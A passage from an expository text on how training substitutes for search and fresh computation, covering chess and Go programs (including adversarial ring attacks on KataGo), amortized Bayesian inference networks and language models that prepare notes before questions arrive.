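Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret. A puzzle usually has one good move, so disagreement means a mistake. An opening has many good moves, so a player can disagree with Stockfish without playing badly. The 22.7 percent for Chess960 openings therefore understates how well the network plays. The 88.8 percent in the last column overstates it, because a shuffled starting position has at most 20 legal moves and a player choosing at random would pick one of the top ten at least half the time. With a dozen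 knights against a bare king, White may also have many winning moves, so the 2 percent agreement there doesn't mean that the other 98 percent of choices were errors.

Whole games give a better measure of strength. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in three tournaments, each against five deliberately weakened chess engines. These were versions of Stockfish in standard chess and Chess960, and versions of Fairy-Stockfish, which supports unusual variants, in Horde. The network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing them all.

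Relative to the average of its five opponents, the network's rating was about 240 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the drop was not due to how the network handled the strange first moves. In Horde, the network won 76 of 500 games. The paper's table lists 31 of those wins as White and 45 as Black, although the text gives 76 as the number for Black alone. As Black, the network had a goal that had never appeared in its training, yet it won more often than it did as White, where the goal was the usual checkmate.

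On Lichess, the network was rated 1550 in standard chess, 1571 in Chess960 and 1178 in Horde. Despite the similar ratings in the first two games, it may have played worse in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so both sides play worse there, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The network ranked above 48.5 percent of Lichess players in standard chess and 42.9 percent in Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues found a much larger rating gap for the smallest of their networks, which was rated 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. That network played mostly against programs, which fits the explanation Mészáros and colleagues give.

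These tests cover several degrees of novelty, which would all count as equally new if we asked only whether a position had occurred before. The networks handled new arrangements of familiar pieces well. With unfamiliar sets of pieces, they followed the rules but often didn't choose the move Stockfish rated best. They played poorly when the game itself changed.

### How much search can training replace?

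Under the break-even rule, an agent either trains for a type of decision or doesn't. In practice, a designer can train it a little more and have it search a little less. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes by the AlphaZero method, saved copies at various stages, and varied how much they searched when they played. On a nine-by-nine board, a program given ten times as much training computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This trade-off held until the program was looking at only one position per move.

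Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He explained the rate of exchange between them by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across the whole distribution of positions.

The measurement also implies how a designer should divide computation between the two. Let C be the computation used in training, d the search per move and T the number of moves the program will play. Multiplying C by 10 divides d by 15, so d is proportional to C^−1.18. The total, C + T·d, is then smallest when

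C = 1.18·T·d.

Training should therefore use about 54 percent of all computation over the program's life, and search should use the other 46 percent. If the program will play 100 times as many moves, the best plan is to train about 8 times as much and search about a twelfth as much per move. More reuse favours training, as the break-even rule predicts, but search remains worthwhile until it falls to the minimum of one position per move.

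This result concerns a single game with a fixed distribution of positions. Each step up in board size multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven, so a wider range of situations can require much more training. The trade-off between training and search may also differ between games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that strength grew considerably more slowly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's Hex data, but it doesn't measure how much search the training could have replaced.

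A later comparison in chess gives a rough idea of how much better judgment of positions reduces the search needed. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, adjusted two versions of Stockfish until each played about as well as Leela with 400 simulations. The version that judged positions with a small neural network had to search about 81,000 positions per move. The version that used rules written by human experts needed about 4.1 million, or 50 times as many. These are counts of positions, not computation, and Leela takes far longer than Stockfish to judge each position.

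### Ring-shaped groups that defeat Go programs

Search guided by a network depends on the network's judgments, and an opponent can look for positions where those are wrong. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group by surrounding it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The training used about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's. Their program gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The program otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

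KataGo without search lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it still lost 95.7 percent of its games. It lost 82 percent of 50 games with a million simulations per move, and 72 percent of 50 games with ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Extra search helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games with more than 2,000 times as many simulations as the original 4,096.

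The way the search works suggests why. It uses the network to choose which moves to explore and to estimate who is winning at the end of each line. If the network misjudges ring-shaped groups throughout the tree, a larger search mostly repeats the same error. The search can correct the error by reaching the capture, but the network's recommendations make it unlikely to explore the moves that lead there. The reliability of fresh computation in an unfamiliar position therefore depends on whether training has covered the positions that the search reaches.

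Such positions are rare in ordinary play. Although KataGo had been in wide use for about three years, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. After they published it, people learned to exploit it themselves. One of the researchers, an expert player, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 percent of games without computer help.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions with these rings. The retrained program won all 50 of its games against the original attacker with only 32 simulations per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games when the program ran 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5 percent when it ran 100,000.

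In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a version of KataGo from May 2024 that had received more than twice as much of this training. It still lost 56 percent of games to a new attacker, even with 65,536 simulations per move. They also ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42 percent of games against it when it used 65,536 simulations per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent as much computation as that KataGo, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096. Retraining and search together were thus effective against some attacks and much less so against others.

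Changing the kind of network didn't solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go, to test whether the weakness came from the convolutional networks that other Go programs use. It lost 78 percent of games to a ring attack at 65,536 simulations.

A person sees all these rings as one kind of problem, and a novice who has learned to defend against one can defend against the rest. The networks' learned categories seem to have been narrower, so training on one ring gave limited protection against another. In searchless chess, by contrast, training on some positions carried over to almost everything in ordinary games. The networks in both cases play at a very high level, so strong play on familiar kinds of positions is weak evidence of how broad the learned categories are elsewhere.

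Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find weaknesses used 18 times as much computation as training the defenders to repair them. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to find varied attacks, or letting a program keep learning as its opponents do.

### Do a program's evaluations agree with one another?

Ratings and agreement with Stockfish compare a program's choices with an outside standard, and a program can do well by it but still be incoherent. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' network once chose a capture that Stockfish rejected, and the network evaluated the position as better for Black. One move later, it evaluated the position as better for White, as Stockfish did.

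The same network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. Its training labels gave every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of success, however many moves it would take. Several moves could therefore share the top rating, and the network had no record of which plan it had been following. It could switch from one winning plan to another and end up with a draw, much as Jonsson and colleagues' agent switched q on and off forever. The labels were correct only for a player who would carry the win through, and the network did not reliably do so. When its five best moves all had ratings above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed them, the researchers restored consistency by having Stockfish choose among them, which added search at decision time.

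Fluri and colleagues systematically compared pairs of judgments that ought to match. For instance, a program's estimate of the result should stay nearly the same after the move it recommends. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. With 400 simulations per position on 400,000 positions from master-level games, its rating changed by more than 0.1 after its recommended move in 2.6 percent of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.03 percent. In one drastic case, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at zero after the move because it allowed checkmate.

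More search made the ratings agree more often. They differed by more than 0.1 in 32.9 percent of cases with one simulation, 7.7 percent with 100, and 0.5 percent with 3,200. Between 100 and 3,200 simulations, each doubling of the search removed roughly 40 percent of the remaining disagreements. Even a low rate can matter over a whole game. If disagreements were independent, a player making 40 moves would meet at least one about 65 percent of the time with 400 simulations and about 18 percent of the time with 3,200.

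Leela's ratings were less consistent on unusual positions. Rotating or reflecting a chess position should not change its rating if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions at random and compared Leela's ratings of each one in different orientations. The largest gap between ratings of the same position was above 0.1 in 6.1 percent of cases. An algorithm that searched for disagreements found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. As with stored plans, an opponent who can choose the positions faces a much less coherent player than the average figures suggest.

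Tests like this require equivalent positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a left-right mirror test for language models that evaluate chess positions. In 349 of its 500 pairs, castling was still possible in the original but not in the reflection, so the two positions allowed different moves. The test accepts a pair if Stockfish rates both positions about equally, so a small difference between a model's answers may be correct.

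Fluri and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Stockfish is the clearest evidence that a program's strength does not determine its coherence. Both versions played about as well as Leela, but the one with a neural network changed its rating of a position by more than 0.1 after its recommended move in 15.8 percent of cases, compared with 8.5 percent for the one with handwritten rules and 50 times as much search. When the researchers cut the second version's search to match the first, its rate rose to 13.5 percent. It would then have lost a large majority of games to the neural-network version, yet it was still slightly more consistent on this test. On rotated boards it did much worse than the neural-network version, with gaps above 0.1 in 19.2 percent of cases against 5.6 percent. The researchers consider these results slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency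 than the quality of the learned judgment.

Most of the Go results measure strength, not coherence, since a player can lose every game and still be coherent. But KataGo's estimates during those games were also inconsistent. It typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, then reversed its estimate, often only one move before it lost the ring. An evaluation based on best play already accounts for the opponent's strongest reply, so that reply should not lower it. A sudden collapse therefore means that the earlier and later evaluations of the same line of play are inconsistent.

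*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) compares judgments more directly. The researchers tried to make Go programs blunder by adding two stones that made no real difference to the position. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against networks without search and more than 58 percent of the time against programs that searched with 50 simulations. Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic because they imply that the program had just played a seemingly poor move.

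Conflicts can also occur within a single network. An AlphaZero-style network produces recommended moves and an estimate of who will win. Its training rewards each for being accurate but doesn't require them to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained such programs on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check every legal position. The programs learned to play perfectly, yet in many positions the network recommended a winning move while predicting a loss. The estimates were least accurate in positions that had come up rarely or never in training. With search, the programs still chose good moves, which concealed these faults.

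Grupen and colleagues then changed the training in two ways to reward agreement. At random points in its practice games, the program chose its move from its win estimates alone, so errors in them affected its play. For each position, the researchers also added the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped version on which the network's estimate differed most from its estimate for the original. In noughts and crosses, a larger version of it and Connect Four, the two changes together reduced the disagreement between moves and estimates by up to 76 percent and the errors on unfamiliar positions by up to half.

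## Networks trained to give Bayesian answers

The chess and Go programs learned to play well, and whatever coherence they had was mostly a by-product. Statisticians can train a network for coherence directly. Bayes' rule determines the probabilities that the network should learn, and a simulation can supply as many training examples as needed.

### Learning Bayes' rule from simulations

A Bayesian model has two parts. The prior gives the probability of each possible hidden cause before any data arrive, and the likelihood gives the probability of each dataset if a particular cause is the true one. Together they determine the posterior, the probability of each cause given the data. Calculating the posterior exactly is often too slow, so statisticians usually approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves step by step among the possible causes and spends more time on the more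 probable ones. They have to run MCMC again for every new dataset.

To amortize this work, the computer many thousands of times draws a cause from the prior and simulates data from it. The network receives only the data and outputs a probability for each cause. The usual training penalty, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true cause. After training, a single pass through the network turns new data into an approximate posterior.

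Suppose half of the simulated coins land heads with probability 0.4 and half with probability 0.6, and the computer tosses each coin ten times. A 0.6 coin is about five times as likely as a 0.4 coin to give seven heads and three tails, so 83.5 percent of the runs with seven heads come from 0.6 coins. If the network gives the 0.6 coin a probability r whenever there are seven heads, its average loss on those runs is

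−0.835·ln r − 0.165·ln(1 − r).

The expected log loss is 0.496 at r = 0.7, 0.448 at r = 0.835 and 0.537 at r = 0.95. It is lowest at r = 0.835, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives. The network can reach this answer by matching the frequencies in the simulations, without ever applying the rule.

The same is true of any dataset y that the simulations produce, because

average loss on y = H(y) + KL(y).

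H(y) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, and the network can't change it. KL(y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true posterior and is zero only if they match. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all datasets, weighted by how often the simulations produce them. With enough flexibility and training, the network would match Bayes' rule on every simulated dataset. Its answers would then all come from one joint distribution, so they would be coherent. But a dataset that the simulations never produce has no weight in the average, so the network could give any answer to it without changing the loss.

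A network can also get good average results without learning to use the evidence. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, recommend simulating new datasets and checking where the true cause ranks among values drawn from the network's posterior. If the network is well calibrated, every rank is equally likely. However, a network that ignored the tosses and always gave each kind of coin a probability of 0.5 could pass this check, because half of the simulated coins are of each kind. They therefore also check that the network's estimates follow the true values.

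Other penalties produce other summaries of the posterior. As Zammit-Mangion and colleagues explain, a network that minimizes squared error learns the posterior average, which after seven heads is a 0.567 chance of heads. Networks can also learn to make choices. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the results of possible experiments and to propose the next one. The final decision is the one with the highest expected utility under those predictions. In training, an experiment's value is how much it raises the expected utility of the best available decision. A medical test that could never change the treatment would therefore have no value, even if it revealed a lot about the patient.

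### A coin that the prior excludes

Suppose the simulated runs have 1,000 tosses each, and the real coin is fair and gives 510 heads. The prior allows only 0.4 and 0.6 coins, so it leaves out the true coin, just as Columbus left out the possibility of a new continent. Bayes' rule gives odds of 1.5^20, or about 3,325 to 1, for the 0.6 coin, which is a probability of 99.97 percent. With 490 heads, it would have given the 0.4 coin the same probability. Both answers are coherent, since they follow from a single joint distribution, but both are wrong. More tosses would usually make the agent even more confident in one of the wrong answers.

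The network may not even give the Bayesian answer. Nearly all the simulated runs have around 400 or 600 heads, and fewer than one in 100 million has between 490 and 510. A training set of a million runs would almost certainly contain none in that range, so the network's answer there would depend on how its learned function happens to behave between the two clusters. It might give the same probability at 495 heads as at 505, even though Bayes' rule requires the odds to differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Training therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy or coherence outside the simulated distribution.

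Computing the answer afresh would correct only the second of these errors. MCMC would give the 99.97 percent that follows from the prior, but the prior is wrong. If the statistician instead treated every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the estimate after 510 heads would be very close to 0.51. An ordinary amortized method would need new simulations and new training to use this new prior.

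*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) avoids much of this retraining by giving the network a description of the model along with the data. The network accepts three types of prior and four types of likelihood, with adjustable parameters, and was trained on problems with up to 16 unknown quantities and 256 observations. Training took less than 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and each answer takes about 15 milliseconds. Someone who realized that a coin might be fair could use the same network with a wider prior of a supported type, but they would have to think of that prior themselves. Adding a new type of likelihood, for counts of events, took about five more GPU-hours of training.

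### How many datasets repay the training

*Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (Mahajan, Gladrow and colleagues, 2024) reports training and running times from which we can calculate how many datasets a network must process before training it saves time overall. The task is to learn functions that describe how the variables in a system affect one another, given a set of observations and a graph of which variables directly affect which. An earlier method, FiP, trains a new model for each dataset, which takes about 30 minutes. The paper's own network, Cond-FiP, took 30 hours to train on about 4 million simulated systems, but then needs at most one minute per dataset.

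Each use of Cond-FiP therefore saves at least 29 minutes. By the break-even rule, 1,800 minutes of training divided by 29 is about 62.1, so Cond-FiP takes less time overall from the 63rd dataset onwards. For the 360 datasets in the main results, Cond-FiP takes 36 hours in total and FiP takes 180. The network had not seen any of these datasets before, only the same kind of problem.

A shorter training run might have been enough. Accuracy improved most when the number of simulated systems rose from 100,000 to 400,000, and only gradually beyond a million. If training time is proportional to the number of systems, stopping at a million would have lowered the break-even point to the 16th dataset.

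Cond-FiP was about as accurate as methods that trained separately on each dataset, even for systems of 100 variables, although its training systems all had 20. It was more accurate when observations were scarce, because it had already learned what millions of similar systems have in common, while the other methods had only those few observations to learn from. Training in advance also saved time. However, Mahajan and colleagues trained Cond-FiP on squared error, so it gives single estimates and no posterior probabilities.

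### The amortization gap

Even on familiar data, a network's answers usually differ from those given by Bayes' rule, because the same parameters have to serve every dataset. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) call this error the amortization gap in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder learns to describe images by a small number of hidden variables. Its decoder turns hidden variables into an image, and its encoder takes an image and outputs an approximate posterior for the hidden variables.

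The encoder can output only distributions from a certain family, such as a separate bell curve for each variable. Part of its error, the approximation gap, would remain even if it always chose the best member of that family. The amortization gap is the extra error from not choosing the best member. Cremer and colleagues measured this gap by optimizing the distribution separately for each image and comparing the result with the encoder's answer. The table gives the average errors for encoders that output bell curves, in nats, the units of log loss with natural logarithms.

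| Images | Total error | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.77 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 7.28 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR) | 52.22 | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap made up about half of the error for digits and 72 percent for photographs. The photographs contain about four times as many values as the digits, but their amortization gap was about seven times as large even per value.

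Cremer and colleagues measured these errors on the training images, so novelty doesn't explain them. A larger encoder reduced the gap for clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But in a separate test, a larger encoder overfitted its training images and did considerably worse on new ones than a model with a more flexible family of distributions. Extra capacity can therefore improve answers to familiar questions without improving answers to new ones.

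*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) compares amortized answers with exact ones. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and computing its exact predictions takes time that grows as the cube of the number of measurements. A neural process averages the measurements' features into a short summary, so it can make approximate predictions in time proportional to the number of measurements.

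The averaging can give different datasets the same summary. In Young's smallest example, someone measures a function at two points between 0 and 1. The points 0.10 and 0.90 give the same summary as 0.45 and 0.55, because the two features cancel in each pair. But the remaining variance should be 0.30 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second. The network has to give both pairs the same answer, so it will be wrong about at least one of them, however long it trains.

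With an idealized encoder, the gap from averaging fell from 0.0082 nats at 50 measurements to 0.0014 at 500. A summary that also records how pairs of features vary together reduced the gap at 500 measurements to 0.000028 nats. But more data didn't remove every error. In an exact Gaussian process, the uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their values. In a neural process that Young trained, it also depended on the values, about as strongly with 1,000 measurements as with five.

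*Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) notes that limited budgets for simulation and training usually leave a network with some error, and offers a test of whether the error arises in summarizing the data or in drawing conclusions from the summary. Further computation on the particular case can reduce such errors. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) points out that a network trained for good average performance may be imprecise on a single dataset, and refines the network's answer by sampling. *ELPAC* (2026) similarly refines a network's estimate of how far a patient's disease has progressed. The network gives a first answer in one pass, and optimization then adjusts that answer to the patient's data. This improved the estimates of disease stage at every amount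 of extra computation tested, without retraining the network.

### Real data that differ from the simulations

How much a network's accuracy drops on unfamiliar data depends on how the data differ from those it was trained on. Cond-FiP's accuracy hardly changed as the functions linking the variables moved away from those in its training, but it fell steadily as the noise distribution moved away. On real measurements from cells and from *E. coli* bacteria, it did about as well as methods trained on those measurements, so the simulations it was trained on were evidently close enough to reality in these cases.

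Ko and Domke's network became badly overconfident when it received much more data than in training. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time did so 87.5 percent of the time on familiar problems and 91 percent with up to 400 observations, but only 57 percent with up to 1,024 observations, four times the training limit. The type of model was familiar, so checking only the prior and likelihood would have revealed nothing new.

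One remedy is to take the real data into account during training. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) analyses the amortization gap when training gives simulated datasets different weights depending on the real one. This makes the network less general, because weights chosen for one dataset may not suit another.

### Accepting the fast answer only when it passes a test

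Li and colleagues combine training with fresh computation in three stages. First, the network gives a fast answer, and the program compares the dataset with 10,000 simulated ones. It reduces each dataset to a few summary numbers and measures how far they lie from the simulated average, relative to their usual variation. If the dataset lies farther from the average than 95 percent of the simulated ones, the program rejects the network's answer.

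The second stage tries to correct a rejected answer by reweighting 2,000 values drawn from the network's posterior. Each value's weight is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the probability the network gave it. If the network gave the 0.6 coin a probability of only 0.5 after seven heads, the weights would raise that probability to 0.835. The correction is unreliable when a few draws have nearly all the weight, so the program uses a statistic called Pareto-k̂ to measure how extreme the largest weights are. If Pareto-k̂ exceeds 0.7, the program runs MCMC, the third stage.

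They tried this on four problems. The first was to estimate the distribution of extreme values, and the second was to analyse simulated yes-or-no outcomes. The other two used real data, from mice judging visual stimuli and from people making quick choices in an online test.

| Problem | Datasets | Fast answer accepted | Reweighted answer accepted | MCMC answer accepted | No answer accepted | Total time | Estimated time with MCMC for all |
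|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 15 min | 85 min |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 95.2% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 5 min | 11.5 h |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 37 min | 37 h |
| Human choices | 15,000 | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 11 h | 193 h |

In the human-choice problem, only 4.5 percent of the datasets were difficult enough to reach MCMC, but they took 80 percent of the total time. If the mixture of easy and difficult cases stayed the same, the whole procedure would save about 44 seconds per person compared with running MCMC for everyone, and these savings would make up for the 85 minutes spent on training by about the 116th person.

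For the extreme-value problem, Li and colleagues drew the test data from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, and nearly half of the datasets failed the first test. The yes-or-no datasets came from the same distribution as the training data, but 4.8 percent still failed. Those were false alarms, which are unavoidable when the cutoff rejects the outermost 5 percent of ordinary cases. Their only harm was some extra computation.

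Earlier training can make fresh computation faster even when the program rejects the network's answer, because MCMC can start from that answer. MCMC needs a warm-up period to find the probable causes. Li and colleagues compared starting it from the network's answer with starting it at random, on 20 difficult datasets from each of the four problems. The network's answers shortened the warm-up for extreme values and human choices. They made little difference for the yes-or-no outcomes, and for mouse perception random starts were faster at first.

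### What the tests miss

The first test rejects datasets that lie far from the simulated average, but a dataset can be near the average and still be unlike anything in the simulations. For the fair coin, for example, if the summary is the number of heads, the simulated average is 500 and the standard deviation is about 101. A result of 510 is only a tenth of a standard deviation from the average, while most simulated runs are about one standard deviation away. This dataset would therefore pass the test more easily than most simulated runs, although training almost certainly included nothing like it.

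Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test sometimes accepts poor answers. When their test data included unfamiliar datasets, those with greater distances tended to have larger errors, but some with small distances had poor answers too. They recommend sending every dataset to the second stage when accuracy matters most.

The second test also has a weakness, because it can check only the values that the network proposes. Suppose the network gave the 0.6 coin a probability of 0.0001 when it should have been 0.835. There would be about an 82 percent chance that 2,000 draws included no 0.6 coin. In that case, all the weights would be equal, and the network's answer would pass the test despite being almost completely wrong. Cremer and colleagues give a similar warning about judging such estimates by how much the weights vary. Log loss makes this mistake unlikely on familiar data, because it heavily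 penalizes a network for giving the true cause a tiny probability. The network has had no such training on unfamiliar data.

MCMC doesn't help if the model is wrong. All three stages use the same prior and likelihood, so even the most careful computation would still give the 0.6 coin a probability of 99.97 percent. A statistician could discover the problem by asking how often either coin would give about 510 heads, but would then have to work out what other kinds of coin to consider. The tests therefore save computation on ordinary cases and catch many unfamiliar ones, but an agent using them may still miss some cases that need more thought.

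### Practised questions in people

In Gershman and Goodman's experiments, answering a simple question influenced people's answers to a harder one that followed, which suggests that people reuse parts of earlier inferences. In *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that people also learn a general mapping from questions to probabilities, much as an amortized network does. Because the mapping has limited capacity, it should be most accurate for the kinds of question people meet most often. This could explain why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some studies and too little weight to new evidence in others. In an experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues produced each error by changing which questions people practised on.

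A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose someone practises on questions where the prior probability is always 10 or 90 percent and the evidence is weak, favouring one answer by 3 to 2. When the prior is 90 percent, the correct posterior is about 93 percent if the evidence agrees with it and 86 percent if it doesn't. Ignoring the evidence and answering with the prior gives an error of about four percentage points or less, so the person has little reason to learn to do better. If a later question has a prior of 90 percent and evidence that favours the other answer by 9 to 1, the correct posterior is 50 percent, and answering with the prior is wrong by 40 points.

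People can also think for longer about a difficult question. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) argue that the brain's visual system gains this flexibility by passing signals repeatedly through the same circuits. They describe an artificial network that classifies images in this way and stops when its confidence reaches a set threshold. It finishes quickly on many images and takes longer on hard ones. Changing the threshold let this one network roughly match the accuracy of three conventional networks of different sizes, using as much computation on average as each. But the network would also stop early on an unfamiliar image if it were confident in a wrong answer.

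## Language models that prepare before the question arrives

Training prepares a model for every question it will receive, while reasoning at decision time serves only one. A language model can also prepare between the two, because it often has the material for its next answer long before anyone asks. A legal assistant may have the case file overnight, and a coding assistant has access to the program while the programmer is at lunch. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models use this idle time to work on such material in advance. The question can be new, as long as the model already has the context it concerns.

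### Splitting a problem into context and question

Normally a model receives a context and a question together and reasons until it has an answer. Lin and colleagues supply the context first. They ask the model to draw useful inferences from it, guess what questions might follow and work out quantities that could help answer them. The model writes the results in notes, which it may rewrite up to ten times. When the question arrives, the model receives the notes in place of the context and answers with much less reasoning. Its weights stay fixed throughout. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, by contrast, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) change some of a model's weights during an offline phase.

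In one test problem, Sofia gets out toys for her brother. She has 33 building blocks, 5 stuffed animals, 12 crayons, 28 stacking rings and a book with 9 pages of 13 stickers each. She also has twice as many action figures as blocks and stuffed animals combined. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 320. This is the context, and the question is how many bouncy balls came in the tube.

A model can do most of the work before it sees the question. For example, given a description of Sofia's toys, it can note in advance that she has 76 action figures and 117 stickers, and that everything except the bouncy balls adds up to 271 of her 320 items, which leaves 49 balls. The same notes also answer other questions, such as how many items Sofia had before she bought the tube of balls.

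### Results

Lin and colleagues split 7,500 grade-school word problems in this way, along with 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the word problems and four reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 on the AIME. They measured computation in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. With preparation, models could reach the same accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens at question time. More preparation raised accuracy by up to a further 13 percent on the word problems and 18 percent on the AIME.

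A model did much worse when the researchers gave it only the context and had it predict and answer the most likely question, so the prepared models were not simply guessing the question. Preparation also generally beat using the same number of question-time tokens on several independent attempts, even though the researchers counted those attempts as a success if any one was right.

On the word problems, the ordinary method did slightly better than preparing in advance when models could use many tokens at question time. Lin and colleagues suspect that notes written before the question contained distracting material, while a model that already knows the question can concentrate on what matters. OpenAI's o1 gained little from preparing. Five sets of notes generally helped more than ten on the word problems.

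The method had a similar weakness on 33 coding tasks, where an agent explored a program in advance using related changes that developers had proposed. The prepared agent needed up to about 1.5 times fewer tokens at low token budgets, but the unprepared agent did better at high ones. The score measured only whether the agent edited the same files as the human developers, not how well its code worked.

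### How much depends on the price of waiting

For the word problems, Lin and colleagues also generated about ten extra questions per context. When ten questions shared one set of notes, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than in their single-question baseline. They counted a token used while a user waits as ten times as expensive as one used in preparation, because fast responses can cost about ten times as much to provide.

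We can treat that price as a variable, t. Suppose a model uses P tokens to prepare and then b tokens on each of n questions, while an unprepared model uses B tokens on each. The total costs are

with preparation: P + n·t·b

without preparation: n·t·B.

Dividing the first by the second gives the relative cost of preparing:

P / (n·t·B) + b / B.

The number of questions and the price appear only as a product, so multiplying the price by ten helps exactly as much as multiplying the number of questions by ten. As an invented example, B could be 1,000, b 200 and P 20,000. These numbers would produce both the fivefold and the 2.5-fold reductions if the baseline is an unprepared model.

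| Questions per context | Price of a question-time token | Cost relative to no preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 20.2 |

Preparation lowers the total cost only if n·t is above 25. A company whose customers leave if they have to wait may reasonably set t at 10 or more. If it cares only about total computation, t is 1, and preparing for ten questions more than doubles the computation used.

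The worst case for preparation is a single unpredictable question. If the notes save only 100 of the 1,000 tokens, preparation lowers the total cost only when t exceeds 200. If they save nothing, preparation triples the cost at t = 10, and no value of t would justify it. The same break-even rule applies here, with the saving per use multiplied by t.

Even when tokens cost the same before and after a question arrives, preparation can save money if enough questions share it. Wild, Takahashi and Uraki (2026), in *RAG Deserves an Index*, had a model extract short factual claims from 500 interview transcripts before anyone asked about them, which took about 26.3 million tokens. The only rival method that matched its accuracy used about 45,500 more tokens per question, so preparation used fewer tokens overall after about 580 questions, or little more than one per transcript. Wild and colleagues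 warn that a collection may never reach that point if it is small, changes quickly or is rarely consulted. In *MemoryCPT* (2026), a question costs 2.6 cents if it is the only one to use a stored memory, and about 0.06 cents once 50 to 100 questions share it.

### Which questions a model can prepare for

Lin and colleagues measured each question's predictability as the probability that another language model, Llama 2, assigned to it given the context. They sorted the word problems into five groups by predictability. Preparation gave a larger advantage in the more predictable groups at the lowest question-time budget, the one tested in this comparison.

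This kind of score is useful for new decisions because a language model can give a probability to a particular question that nobody has asked yet, whereas counting past cases estimates how often something new will turn up. An agent could use these probabilities to decide which contexts are worth preparing, though Lin and colleagues leave that to future work. They also observe that the predictable questions were far simpler than the unpredictable ones, so difficulty may explain some of the difference between the groups.

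Even when a question is surprising, a model can do most of the work of answering it from the context before the question arrives. One of the least predictable questions concerns Isabella and Pavel, who have 199 minutes to walk to a grocery store. They take 19 minutes to reach a library, 11 more to reach a park, and then twice that combined time to reach a mall. The question adds that they wasted 48 minutes getting coffee first, and asks how long they have left. A model could not have predicted the coffee, but it could have worked out in advance that 109 minutes would remain at the mall, and would then need only one subtraction to answer. The third premise of the argument, that stored answers don't help with a new decision, fails here even though the exact question is new.

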